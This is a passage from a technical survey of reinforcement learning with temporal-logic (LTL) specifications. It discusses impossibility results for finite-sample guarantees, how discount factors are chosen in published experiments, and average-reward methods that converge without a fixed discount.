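At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a finite-sample guarantee for all safety specifications, which require the agent never to leave a set of safe states. Their proof uses a single specification, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each non-finitary formula separately. The two papers also define the guarantee differently, so the impossibility does not depend on one way of counting samples.

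Finitary formulas do have a guarantee. The designer runs a finite automaton alongside the environment, pays a reward of 1 when it accepts and stops each episode after H steps. A published algorithm for finite-horizon rewards, ORLC, then needs at most about

(|S| · |A| · H³/ε² + |S|² · |A| · H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states in the product. That number can be very large, because the size of the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But the bound contains no transition probabilities.

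A fixed horizon limits how much a rare event can change the satisfaction probability. If the robot falls off the ledge with probability p per step, it falls within H steps with probability at most Hp. With p = 0.000001, waiting satisfies "a holds for the first thousand steps" with probability about 0.999, so a learner that never detects the risk of falling loses almost nothing. For "always a", the same risk lowers the satisfaction probability of waiting from one to zero.

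### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples existing algorithms need. They tested all fifteen combinations of five reward schemes and three learning algorithms. The reward schemes were one from Sadigh and colleagues, the two-discount scheme, the sink scheme, and two variants of the sink scheme with earlier rewards. The learning algorithms were Q-learning and two close relatives, Double Q-learning and SARSA, all with shrinking step sizes.

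The first task was F goal in one of the mirror-image environments, with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. For each of the 105 settings, the researchers repeated training until they could estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, how often it produced a policy within ε = 0.1 of the best. When the true frequency is near one half, that takes about 2,500 training runs.

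For Q-learning with two discount factors, the success frequency starts at zero for each p and rises to one along an S-shaped curve. Smaller values of p shift the curve towards larger sample sizes. The frequency probably starts at zero rather than one half because an agent with equal estimates picks an action at random at every step, and this policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5, which is more than 0.1 below the best possible. The other combinations gave similar results.

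The paper reports that the number of samples needed for a success frequency of 0.9 grows "exponentially" as p decreases. The five values of p form a geometric progression, each about 3.16 times smaller than the last. At these values, the lower bound with δ = 0.1 is about 15, 50, 160, 510 and 1,600 samples. This growth is exponential only in the number of steps along the progression, or in the number of zeros after the decimal point in p, but it is linear in 1/p. If an algorithm's requirement grew faster than 1/p in this environment, its exploration or its updates would be the cause, because a learner that makes full use of the first exit does not need more samples. The impossibility theorem holds however fast the requirement grows, as long as it has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

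The second task was F goal on a grid with cells that trap the robot, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. Each move succeeds with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the robot in place. Since p ranged from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of moving was between 0.1 and 0.4, much higher than that of the very rare transitions in the proof. Together, the two tasks are good evidence that the number of samples these fifteen combinations need depends on the transition probabilities. The theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid such a dependence, which no experiment could establish.

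### Convergence at no common rate

This is consistent with the convergence theorems for Q-learning and for the surrogate rewards, because those theorems apply to a fixed environment as the number of samples grows. The probability (1 − p)^N of seeing no exit goes to zero as N grows with p fixed above zero, but it goes to one as p goes to zero with N fixed. For example, if p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, then after a billion samples every algorithm fails with probability at least 0.4 in one of the two environments, although an algorithm may converge in both. Convergence of this kind is pointwise but not uniform.

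The theorem allows even a much stronger kind of convergence. For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability one, returns only optimal policies from some finite stage onwards, but nobody can tell which stage that is without knowing the environment.

The user also cannot tell that learning has finished by waiting until the estimates stop changing. If the agent starts with a table of zeros in a mirror-image environment, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so a table that has not changed for a million steps may still change completely.

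### A finite-sample guarantee for the surrogate

Unlike the specification, the surrogate reward can have a finite-sample guarantee when its discount factors are fixed below one. In 2021, Yang and colleagues conjectured that every surrogate objective in this literature has such a guarantee at any fixed parameter setting. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves the conjecture for the two-discount scheme.

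Their proof uses uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within that tolerance of each other. F goal lacks this property because, for any H, two runs can share their first H steps and then only one of them reaches the goal, so one has value one and the other zero. In the two-discount scheme, the return from any step onwards lies between zero and one, so whatever happens after step H changes the value by at most γ^H, where γ is the larger discount factor. At γ = 0.99999 and a tolerance of 0.01, a horizon of about 460,000 steps is enough.

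The inequality in the 2023 paper is cruder and gives about 1.6 million steps. The paper's formula for H also rounds the base-2 logarithm of γ up to a whole number. The result is zero for any γ above one half, so the formula works only without the rounding. Neither point affects the theorem.

The rest of the proof turns the surrogate into a finite-horizon problem by cutting each run off after H steps, treating every possible history as a separate state, and giving the run's approximate value as a reward at the end. ORLC then learns a near-optimal policy, with a bound that depends on the tolerance, the failure probability, the numbers of states and actions, and the fixed parameters. Yang and colleagues also show that a computer can calculate H whenever it can approximate the objective's value to any desired accuracy.

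The bound is finite but useless in practice. With three states and two actions, there are up to 6^H histories, and for H = 460,000, 6^H has more than 350,000 digits. It is more direct to merge the two discount factors into one, as in the previous section, and then apply an efficient algorithm for ordinary discounted rewards to the product. Alur and colleagues prove that the merging step is correct in general.

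The 2023 paper also defines the surrogate slightly differently from the version that Q-learning maximises. Its definition uses an oracle that picks the best silent moves for each complete run, whereas a real agent has to choose them before it knows how the run will continue. The truncation argument still works if the silent moves are part of the agent's actions, because the value depends very little on anything after step H.

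What such a guarantee means for the specification is easiest to see in the mirror-image environments. With two discount factors, repeating the right action has a surrogate value of about

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99999 and p = 0.0000001, repeating the right action has a value of about 0.0099, and repeating the wrong action has a value of zero. If the user asks for a policy within 0.01 of the best surrogate value, both policies qualify, although the first satisfies F goal with probability one and the second with probability zero. An algorithm can therefore meet its guarantee without ever seeing an exit. To exclude the wrong policy, the user would have to choose a tolerance below 0.0099, but finding that threshold requires knowing p.

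An exact maximiser of the surrogate would at least choose the right policy in this example, but not in the leaking-loop example when the discount factor is below the threshold. A finite-sample guarantee for the surrogate therefore provides no information about the satisfaction probability unless the user also knows how the surrogate relates to that probability in their environment.

Yang and colleagues say the same proof also works for the approaches of Sadigh, Hasanbeig and Hahn and their colleagues. They do not carry out the proof for these approaches, and the claim is false for the sink scheme. Under F goal, a run takes accepting transitions forever if it reaches the goal and takes none otherwise. A policy's surrogate value therefore equals its satisfaction probability for every ζ, and the impossibility theorem applies to the surrogate itself. This makes the 2021 conjecture false for the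 sink scheme at every parameter setting. The conjecture is also false for the biased discount, and for the two-discount scheme with γ set to one, because neither discounts the steps before the goal.

### No discounted reward is right in every environment

The failures so far concern particular reward schemes, but Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for reachability in general if the designer does not know the transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run and the designer chooses both the reward and the discount factor after seeing the states, actions, labels and specification. For any such choice, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is not optimal for the specification earns the highest reward.

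In the example, the agent starts by choosing between two actions. Action 1 leads to the target with probability s and otherwise to a state from which the agent can never reach it. Action 2 leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the target with probability x at each step.

1. Suppose first that s = 1 and x = 0. Action 1 always succeeds and action 2 never does, so a correct reward must give action 1 a higher value, by some margin.
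2. Because of the discounting, everything after some step t adds up to less than half of that margin.
3. Now let x be positive, but so small that the agent almost certainly waits longer than t steps. The value of action 2 hardly changes, and action 1 still has the higher value.
4. Finally, lower s slightly below one, by too little to remove the lead of action 1. Action 2 now reaches the target with certainty and action 1 does not, but action 1 still has the higher value.

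The loss can be large. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the target and γ = 0.99999. If s = 0.5 and x = 0.000001, action 1 has a value of about 0.5 and action 2 about 0.09, so the agent chooses action 1 and gives up certain success for an even chance. Raising γ to 0.999999999 corrects this ranking, but the agent makes the same mistake when x is 10⁻¹¹.

The theorem assumes that the designer leaves the environment unchanged. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation that also adds states or random moves, as the sink scheme does, could preserve exact optimality for every LTL specification in every environment. They rule this out for approximate optimality when the new objective is a discounted reward. Discounted rewards are robust, but temporal specifications are not. An objective is robust if a policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong estimate of the transition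 probabilities is still nearly optimal in the real environment. On the ledge, the policy that is optimal for a tiny positive p falls 0.2 short of the optimum when p = 0. Alur and colleagues give a safety example in which the shortfall is 1.

No translation to discounted reward guarantees that near-optimal policies for the reward give near-optimal policies for the specification, at least among translations that take at most one step in the original environment for each step in the new one. If one did, the specification would be robust, as discounted reward is, but it is not. This holds even if the accuracy required for the reward may differ between environments.

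A finite-sample guarantee for a non-finitary objective therefore needs prior knowledge about the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues list three kinds that suffice: the smallest non-zero transition probability, the mixing time (how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) and the expected conditional distance (the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it).

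## How discount factors are chosen in experiments and what the choice assumes

Researchers must choose the discount factors and the amount of training for every experiment, but the theorems don't specify values for either. The published results are still often good. Bozkurt and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues, for example, both learned optimal policies in small environments. How far such results carry over to an unknown environment depends on how the researchers chose their parameters and how they knew that the policy was optimal.

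### A horizon much longer than the episode

In the first case study of Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot has to settle in a cell labelled a or b without entering an unsafe cell. It moves on a 20-cell grid, going in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. The product MDP has 80 states. The researchers trained for 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, each from a random starting state, with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. They gradually lowered both the step size and the probability of a random action from 1.0 to 0.1 and then to 0.001. The paper gives no reason for these values.

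At γ = 0.99999, the effective horizon is 100,000 steps, a thousand times the length of a 100-step episode. A robot that spends an entire episode in an accepting state collects only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, although the state's value is one. Q-learning closes this gap by bootstrapping: each update uses the table's estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. For an accepting state that the robot never leaves, each update moves the estimate Q towards 0.01 + 0.99 · Q, so Q converges to one. With a step size of 0.1, an entry that starts at zero reaches 0.99 after about 4,600 updates, which can come from 46 separate episodes. The paper's update rule does not assign zero value to the last state of an episode, so cutting the episode short does no harm.

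Bootstrapping cannot supply transitions that the agent has never sampled. If the agent spread its ten million steps evenly over the 320 pairs of product state and move, it would sample each pair about 31,000 times. If a transition from one pair had a probability of one in a million, there would be a 97% chance that the agent never sampled it.

Wrong initial values also persist, as in the pit example. The published algorithm does not specify the initial values, but with γ so close to one, starting from a table of zeros or a table of ones can lead to different policies.

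The agent also learns nothing about states it cannot reach within an episode. Random starting states prevent this on the grid. In the second case study, the baby-minding task with 940 product states, the researchers ended episodes after 1,000 steps and returned the robot to its charger. The robot therefore never visits a state in training that takes more than 1,000 steps to reach from the charger.

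The grid is an easy test of both discount factors. Only absorbing cells carry the labels a and b, so if the guess is made too early, the run visits one accepting state before the automaton rejects it, and gains at most 1 − γ_B = 0.01. No failing policy can accumulate accepting steps the way waiting on the ledge does. The other discount factor, γ, matters mainly for choosing between a short route that enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2 and a longer route that is certain to succeed. Even if the longer route took 50 extra steps, any γ above 0.9956 would rank it higher. The method would therefore probably have worked with a much lower γ, so its success is weak evidence that 0.99999 is high enough elsewhere.

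The researchers measured the error by comparing the estimated satisfaction probabilities with the correct ones, for different numbers of episodes and over 100 repetitions. They plot the average L2 norm of the error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) but give no values for it in the text. An error of 0.05 in each of 20 cells gives a norm of about 0.22, as does an error of 0.22 in a single cell. The norm does not show whether the policy is optimal. Computing it also requires the correct probabilities, which are available here because the researchers defined the grid themselves.

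The step sizes in a finite run can neither satisfy nor violate the conditions of the convergence theorem, because those conditions concern infinite sums. Any finite schedule can be extended to one that satisfies them.

### Why the "deferred" model needed a high ζ

Hahn and colleagues ran an experiment on a two-chain model called "deferred" that shows how much a finite run can differ from the theorem. One action leads through accepting transitions to certain failure, and the other leads to certain success, so the theorem allows every ζ between zero and one. Yet the learned policy had a satisfaction probability of only 0.5 until ζ was high. The result for each ζ is an average of five training runs, each with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps.

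The correct surrogate values are 1 for the second action and 1 − ζᵏ for the first, where k is the number of accepting transitions in the chain. With 41 states and two chains, k is probably about 20, so at ζ = 0.1 the two values differ by about 10⁻²⁰. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to 1, so the actions would tie even if their values were computed from the exact transition probabilities.

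At ζ = 0.5, the difference is about a millionth. A computer can represent that, but the agent would hardly ever see evidence of it. If the agent entered the first chain in 10,000 episodes, the chance that any of them reached the end without going to the sink would be about 0.01. At ζ = 0.8, the difference is about 0.01, and roughly a hundred of the 10,000 episodes would reach the end. Whether the agent then distinguishes the two actions depends on the noise in its estimates and on how close two estimates must be for the software to treat them as equal.

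The figure of 0.5 comes from how Mungojerrie, the software the researchers used, handles ties. It mixes all the actions that share the highest estimate, which is sensible when their true values are equal. Suppose a product has one state with two loops, only one of them accepting. Both loops have value one, because an agent that takes the non-accepting loop now can take the accepting one later. Always taking the non-accepting loop fails, but mixing the two succeeds with probability one. In the "deferred" model, the agent cannot correct a wrong choice later, so a false tie sends half of the runs down the wrong chain.

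Hahn and colleagues note that numerical computation may need a high ζ. So even where the theorem requires no knowledge of the environment, a good choice of ζ depends on how many accepting transitions a failing run can take. For the two values to differ by at least 0.1, ζ must be above about 0.89 when k = 20 and about 0.998 when k = 1,000.

At ζ = 0.9999, the highest value with a reported estimate, both estimates were correct although few episodes reached the sink. If half of the episodes took the second chain and spent 60 steps each in the accepting component, the whole training run would contain only about 60 arrivals at the sink. Bootstrapping makes correct estimates possible with so few arrivals because each one raises the estimate and the undiscounted steps in between do not lower it.

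The researchers confirmed the learned probabilities for all 21 models with a model checker that had access to the complete MDP. Their results table does not list the values of ζ.

### Settings in later papers

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise existing methods for relying on assumptions about the environment, or knowledge of it, to choose key parameters. They write that even with such knowledge it is unclear how to choose them, and that experiments test the choice only indirectly. Their method is the generalised two-discount scheme described earlier, with an upper bound U on the reward in place of 1 − γ_B. A counter tracks accepting steps, and the reward for each one rises in proportion to the number before it, reaching U after K accepting steps, so a run that soon fails earns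 little.

Shao and Kwiatkowska set U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in all three environments, which they describe as relatively loose bounds that ensure optimality. They kept the step size and the exploration rate at 0.1. They set K to 10 in two environments and to 5 in the third, where the patrol points lie far apart, so knowledge of the map influenced this choice. Every 10,000 training steps, they used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to compute the current policy's satisfaction probability from the policy and the environment's transition probabilities. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

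One environment is the corridor and gate from the discount-threshold section, for which the paper's formula recommends U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The formula assumes a satisfaction gap of about 0.5, according to the appendix. The gap here is 0.8, but γ = 0.95 is still too low with a constant reward of 0.1, which the paper's theorem allows. In the model file printed in the paper, the gate opens with probability 0.8 and the robot takes ten non-accepting steps to reach its goal, so the optimal policy is worth 0.8 · 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.48. The corridor offers ten accepting steps after one non-accepting step and then ends in failure, which is worth 0.95 · (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.62. A user who relied on the formula with a constant reward would therefore end up with a policy that always fails. At the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the optimal policy is worth 0.72 and the corridor 0.64, so the optimal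 policy is correctly preferred.

The lead of 0.08 at γ = 0.99 is also about the same size as the noise in the estimate for the gate cell, which has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with a constant step size of 0.1. A learner with a constant reward may therefore keep switching between the two policies however long it trains, which may be why the constant-reward methods did worse on this task. One of the researchers' variants, which has no counter, remained unstable, and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues converged more slowly.

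In these comparisons, Shao and Kwiatkowska ran that scheme with γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 instead of the published 0.99 and 0.99999. They ran the sink scheme with ζ = 0.995 in the gate environment and 0.99 in the others. On an icy 8 × 8 grid where two moves in three go sideways, their two fastest methods reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. This ranking holds for these parameters but might not hold if each method used its own best ones.

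Their sensitivity test has a similar limit. Because stricter values did no harm in the gate environment, they conclude that loose parameters work well even with limited knowledge of the environment. But the robot's goal there is an accepting state that it never leaves. On a patrol with one other step between accepting visits, a policy that is certain to succeed would have a value of only about 0.50 under U = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

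The effect of γ also depends on the starting values. Shao and Kwiatkowska start every table entry at 2U, or 0.2, to encourage exploration. In a rejecting component, these values decay about a thousand times more slowly at γ = 0.99999 than at γ = 0.99, so raising γ for safety without changing the starting values could make learning much worse.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* contains the same experiments and settings, so it adds no independent evidence. It is more explicit, though, that the theory assumes finitely many states and actions.

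*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) presents a more recent method that learns a model. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it after every step. It plans by simulating runs in environments drawn from this distribution. When the states are continuous, a deep neural network estimates the value of the point where a simulation stops, so the convergence theorem for the tabular case does not apply.

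Such an agent has to start from a prior distribution, which is an explicit assumption about rare events. Suppose it initially gives a weight of one to staying on the ledge and one to falling. After waiting 10,000 steps without a fall, it puts the probability of falling at 1/10,002. A Q-learning agent with the same experience has nothing in its table that reflects the risk of falling.

Other recent work, including *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* and *PlatoLTL* (2026), trains a single agent to follow many formulas. Each formula has its own product and therefore its own discount threshold, so a single discount factor used for all of them must be high enough for the formula with the highest threshold.

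| Work | Discount parameters and their basis | How the researchers checked success | Meaning of "sample-efficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999; no reason given | error against the correct probabilities; inspection of the policy | no such claim |
| Hahn and colleagues, "deferred" model | ζ varied, up to 0.9999 | model checker with the full MDP | no such claim |
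| Shao and Kwiatkowska | U = 0.1, γ = 0.99; "relatively loose" | PRISM, every 10,000 steps | fewer training steps to the optimum than other methods |
| *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* | as in the 2023 paper | as in the 2023 paper | learning from relatively few training samples |
| Hau and Abate | a general γ between zero and one | satisfaction compared with model-free methods | better use of experience than model-free methods |

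In the last three works, "sample-efficient" describes the outcome of a comparison, not a finite-sample guarantee. The number of samples also depends on what the researchers count as one. Shao and Kwiatkowska use each environment step to update the table for every automaton state, by working out what the automaton would have done from each state. This is legitimate because the designer knows the automaton. In their largest environment, an office with icy patches, their timings suggest that adding these updates to the counter method cut the steps to convergence from about 3.4 million to 0.7 million. Hau and Abate's planner likewise generates its simulated steps without interacting with the environment.

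### Tuning against a known answer

PRISM needs the environment's transition probabilities to compute a policy's satisfaction probability. Anyone who has the transition probabilities can also compute an optimal policy without learning. If researchers adjust the discount factor until a model checker confirms the policy, or compare the policy with an optimum they already know, their choice therefore relies on information that the theorem's agent does not have. Shao and Kwiatkowska recommend PRISM as a platform for comparing algorithms and tuning the key parameters.

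Deciding when to stop training raises the same problem. The researchers could say that a method converged after 150,000 steps because they had checked its policy with the model checker every 10,000 steps. Without those checks, nothing would have indicated that the policy had become optimal and that training could stop.

Such an experiment shows that suitable parameters exist for one environment, which the theorem already guarantees, and that someone who has the model can find them. It also gives a realistic figure for the amount of training, which the theorem cannot provide, but it offers no method for choosing parameters without the model.

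Tuning is ordinary practice, however, and researchers don't expect a theorem to give the step size for a particular robot. Comparing algorithms requires a standard of success, and a model checker provides a far better one than the learner's own value estimates. If researchers fix the parameters beforehand and use the checker only to grade the result, the learner gets no information about the environment from the checker.

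A designer also often knows enough about a system's structure to choose suitable discount factors. To get within a given distance of the best policy, it is enough to bound how long failing runs keep collecting accepting steps and how long successful runs go without them. For example, suppose a policy waits in a grid cell where a single sideways slip means failure. With the slip probabilities used by Bozkurt and colleagues, it fails within about ten moves on average, so γ_B = 0.99 overstates its value by at most 0.1. Similarly, a designer can use a map of the building to bound how long a patrol takes. With bounds like these, the designer can choose the discount factors before training, without a model checker.

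This reply defends the methods well as engineering tools, but it replaces a guarantee for every finite environment with one that holds only where leaks are frequent enough and returns fast enough. Such bounds can also leave less margin than they appear to. If failure requires three slips in a row, each with probability 0.1, it happens after 1,110 moves on average, and keeping the same limit of 0.1 on the error would require γ_B above 0.9999. Designers also tend to know least about the rarest faults, which push the threshold highest.

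The reply does not apply to parameters that researchers have only tuned on benchmarks. A value that works in three test environments does not bound leaks or return times in a fourth. Shao and Kwiatkowska list dropping all assumptions about the environment as an open problem. Alur and colleagues' result rules this out for near-optimal policies with a discounted reward, so researchers who use such rewards have to decide which assumptions to make and how to state them.

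### What a run can report

A paper can easily make its assumptions visible, starting with a full list of parameters. Besides the discount factors, the list should include the table's starting values, the step-size schedule, the treatment of an episode's last step and the tie-breaking rule, since each can change the learned policy. The researchers should also explain how they chose the values, and whether they used a model checker or a known optimum in doing so.

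The researchers can next test sensitivity by repeating training with 1 − γ_B ten times smaller and 1 − γ a hundred times smaller, so that slow successful loops don't lose value, and by training long enough for the new values. If the policy changes, either the first setting was too low or one of the runs was too short. If it does not change, the result is reassuring only for leaks in the range tested. In the leaking-loop example with p = 0.000001, an exact maximiser prefers the failing policy at ζ = 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, so agreement across these four settings would not reveal the error.

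Discount factors also imply assumptions, which can be stated as numerical limits. As in the leaking-loop example, a loop of accepting steps that is certain to fail has a surrogate value above one half if its leak per step is below (1 − ζ)/ζ, or (1 − γ_B)/γ_B in the two-discount scheme. A loop that is certain to succeed has a surrogate value below one half if there are more than roughly (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ) other steps between accepting visits. The table gives the exact limits for the published settings, assuming a constant reward.

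| Setting | A loop that always fails is worth more than 0.5 if its leak per step is below | A loop that always succeeds is worth less than 0.5 if the other steps per round number at least |
|---|---|---|
| γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 0.0101 | 1,016 |
| γ_B = 0.9, γ = 0.99 (Shao and Kwiatkowska) | 0.111 | 12 |
| ζ = 0.995 (Shao and Kwiatkowska, sink scheme) | 0.0050 | no limit |
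| ζ = 0.9999 (Hahn and colleagues, "deferred" model) | 0.0001 | no limit |

The learned policy can still be correct when one of these limits is crossed, because the ranking depends on which other policies are available. A patrol worth 0.4 still ranks first if every alternative is worth less. But if the robot's rounds take 200 steps, the second row is a risky choice. Shao and Kwiatkowska's counter lowers the value of loops that fail within the first few accepting steps, but has little effect on loops that last for hundreds.

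Finally, researchers can estimate the satisfaction probability separately from the value table, by freezing the policy and running it in fresh episodes. If each episode clearly satisfied or violated the formula, 738 episodes would be enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence in any environment. *PlatoLTL* and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* both define the satisfaction probability as the average over runs of a number that is one if the run satisfies the formula and zero otherwise, which suggests such a test.

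For most formulas, however, a finite episode does not always show whether the formula is satisfied. For F goal, the share of episodes that reach the goal estimates a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, since the others might have reached it later. For G not trap, the share that avoid the trap estimates an upper bound. For F G goal, an episode does not show whether the formula is satisfied unless the researchers know that the robot has entered a component it cannot leave.

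Fresh episodes can always support a claim about a fixed number of steps. If a robot waits on the ledge for a million steps in total without falling, and the chance of a fall is the same at every step, that chance is below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The robot will then stay on the ledge for the next thousand steps with probability at least 0.997. But the same data are compatible with a satisfaction probability of zero for "always a".

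## Methods that converge without a fixed discount factor

No fixed discount factor is high enough for every environment, but a learner can raise the discount factor in stages, maximise a long-run average instead of a discounted sum, or estimate the transition probabilities and work without rewards. Since 2022, researchers have proved convergence for a method of each kind. The impossibility theorem still applies, so none of these methods has a finite-sample guarantee that covers every environment.

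### A reward that depends on the run so far

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* first translates the specification into a long-run average reward. The reward comes from a reward machine, a finite-state device that reads each transition, updates its state and outputs a number. A reward that depends only on the current transition is not enough. In the paper's example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it stays at its starting point forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying there. A car that stays there without ever visiting the station gets the same average, so no choice of such rewards can distinguish the two.

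Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then find accepting end components of the product, which here uses a deterministic Rabin automaton. The paper uses only components with exactly one action per state, because a component with more actions may also contain a loop that avoids the accepting states. If every step inside such a component were rewarded, an agent in that loop would collect the full reward. With one action per state, an agent that keeps to these actions visits the whole component again and again, including its accepting states. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent takes a different action, and nothing after that.

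If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records the transitions taken so far and computes the components from them. When a new transition appears, the machine updates its record, and an agent that had lost its reward gets another chance to earn it. On the ledge with p = 0.0001, a robot that waits soon appears to be in an accepting component and earns 1 at each step. When it falls, the new transition shows that waiting can lead to the pit, and the rewards stop. The robot falls after a finite time with probability one, so the average reward of waiting is zero, equal to its satisfaction probability.

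The proof that the translation is correct has two parts:

- No policy has an average reward above its satisfaction probability. A run earns an average of one only if it stays forever in a component of its own list. With probability one, every action that it keeps using eventually produces all its possible outcomes, so the component really exists and the run satisfies the specification.
- Some policy has an average reward equal to the highest satisfaction probability. An optimal policy can switch to the prescribed actions as soon as it enters a real accepting component, and its average from then on is one.

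If a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, its satisfaction probability is also within ε of the best possible. Discounted rewards cannot guarantee this in general.

The drawback is the machine's size, since it needs separate states for every possible list. With a Rabin automaton of three states, the product for the ledge has nine states and two actions, and each action could lead to any of three environment states. There are therefore 54 conceivable transitions and 2⁵⁴ lists, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. A single run passes through at most 55 of these lists, because the list only grows, but the learning problem still expands quickly. A designer who knows which transitions are possible needs a machine only about as large as the automaton.

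### Raising the discount factor in stages

Learning to maximise an average reward is hard in itself, because average reward has no finite-sample guarantee for unknown environments either. Earlier convergence proofs also restricted the structure of the environment, often by requiring that every state be reachable from every other. The reward machine breaks that requirement, since its list of transitions never gets shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids it by solving a sequence of discounted problems. At iteration k, the method calls any algorithm that has a finite-sample guarantee for discounted rewards, with these settings:

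- discount factor 1 − 1/k
- tolerance 1/k
- failure probability 1/k²

The failure probabilities sum to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed iterations is below two, and with probability one only finitely many fail. If iteration k succeeds, it returns a policy whose discounted value is within 1/k of the best. As k grows, each policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its average reward. As with satisfaction probabilities, a gap separates the best average reward of any deterministic positional policy from the next best. Once the remaining errors are smaller than that gap, every successful iteration returns an exactly optimal policy. So with probability one, all policies after some iteration are optimal. The schedule eventually passes the Blackwell discount factor, so the method doesn't require knowing its value.

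The proof treats the set of positional policies as finite, which is true only for deterministic ones. The result can fail for randomised policies. At iteration k, a policy could stay in a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step, but leave with probability 1/(2k³) at each step for a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Its discounted value is within 1/k of the optimum, so the iteration counts as a success, but its average reward is zero because it eventually leaves the loop. This is easy to fix because an algorithm that solves an estimated model can always return a deterministic policy.

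The proof does not establish when the last non-optimal policy appears, but the leaking loop shows how late it can appear. If the alternative succeeds half the time, discounting ranks the two policies correctly only from about iteration 1,000 when the leak is 0.001, and from about iteration one million when the leak is one in a million. At iteration k, the effective horizon is k and the tolerance is 1/k, so even the best possible method for discounted rewards needs about k⁵ samples per state-action pair in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At iteration 1,000, that is 10¹⁵ samples. The paper suggests reusing estimates from earlier iterations to save samples, and reports no experiments.

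### Learning from a single run

Kazemi and colleagues use neither discounting nor resets. Their model-free agent learns from one uninterrupted run, as a controller in a factory might have to. The method works only for restricted classes of environments and specifications. They presented it at a conference in 2022 and extended it in a journal article in 2026.

The environment must be communicating, which means that from any state some policy can reach any other. The ledge is not communicating, because the robot cannot leave the pit. An agent with only one run could not learn much there anyway, since it could not try anything else after its first fall.

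The specification must be an absolute liveness property, which means that it can be satisfied and that adding any finite sequence of labels in front of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. F goal, F G a and G F a qualify, and so does the specification for the ledge, (F G a) or (F G b). G not trap does not qualify, because the added labels may include a trap. Putting F in front of any satisfiable formula makes it an absolute liveness property, but this changes the meaning of G not trap, because F G not trap allows any finite number of visits to the trap. The method therefore cannot enforce a requirement that something never happens.

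Under these two restrictions, the highest satisfaction probability is always zero or one. If an attempt fails, the agent can return to the start and try again, and the failed attempt only adds a finite prefix to the next one. If each attempt has a positive chance of success, one eventually succeeds.

This removes the hardest cases for discounted methods as well. The sink scheme has no discount threshold in this setting, at least for an exact maximiser, because success with probability one is possible. The main advantage of the average-reward method is that the agent can learn without resets.

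This requires the product to be communicating too, which it may not be even if the environment is. For example, under (F G a) or (F G not a), an agent that has guessed "always a" can never change its guess. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state without changing the environment's state. The agent may use it at any time but receives a negative reward c for doing so. Accepting transitions give a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0. Restarting the automaton is legitimate because the specification does not depend on any finite part of the past.

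Average reward favours policies with frequent accepting steps, and this preference misled the agent in the second counterexample of Hahn and colleagues. Here it is harmless among policies that eventually stop restarting the automaton. In a communicating product, the agent can always move from a component with a low average to one with the highest average. If the highest average is positive, an optimal policy ends up with probability one in components that contain accepting transitions, and so satisfies the specification with probability one, however often those transitions occur.

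The learning algorithm is Differential Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward alongside the usual table. After each step, it computes an error and corrects both:

error = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · error

r̄ ← r̄ + η · α · error

Here η is a fixed positive number. The entries measure how much more or less reward than the average the agent can expect to collect from a given point, so they stay finite without a discount factor. The convergence theorem requires a communicating product, suitably shrinking step sizes and infinitely many updates of every state-action pair. It also requires that the update counts of the most and least frequently updated pairs stay within a constant factor of each other, and that the Bellman equation have a unique solution up to an additive constant. Like the theorem for ordinary Q-learning, it doesn't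 bound the time to convergence.

The method also works in weakly communicating environments, where the agent eventually leaves some states for good, whatever its policy, and then stays among states that can all reach one another. In these environments, the specification must also remain true after any finite prefix of the run is removed, as G F a does. F goal does not qualify, because the goal may be among the states that the agent leaves.

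### A threshold for the penalty

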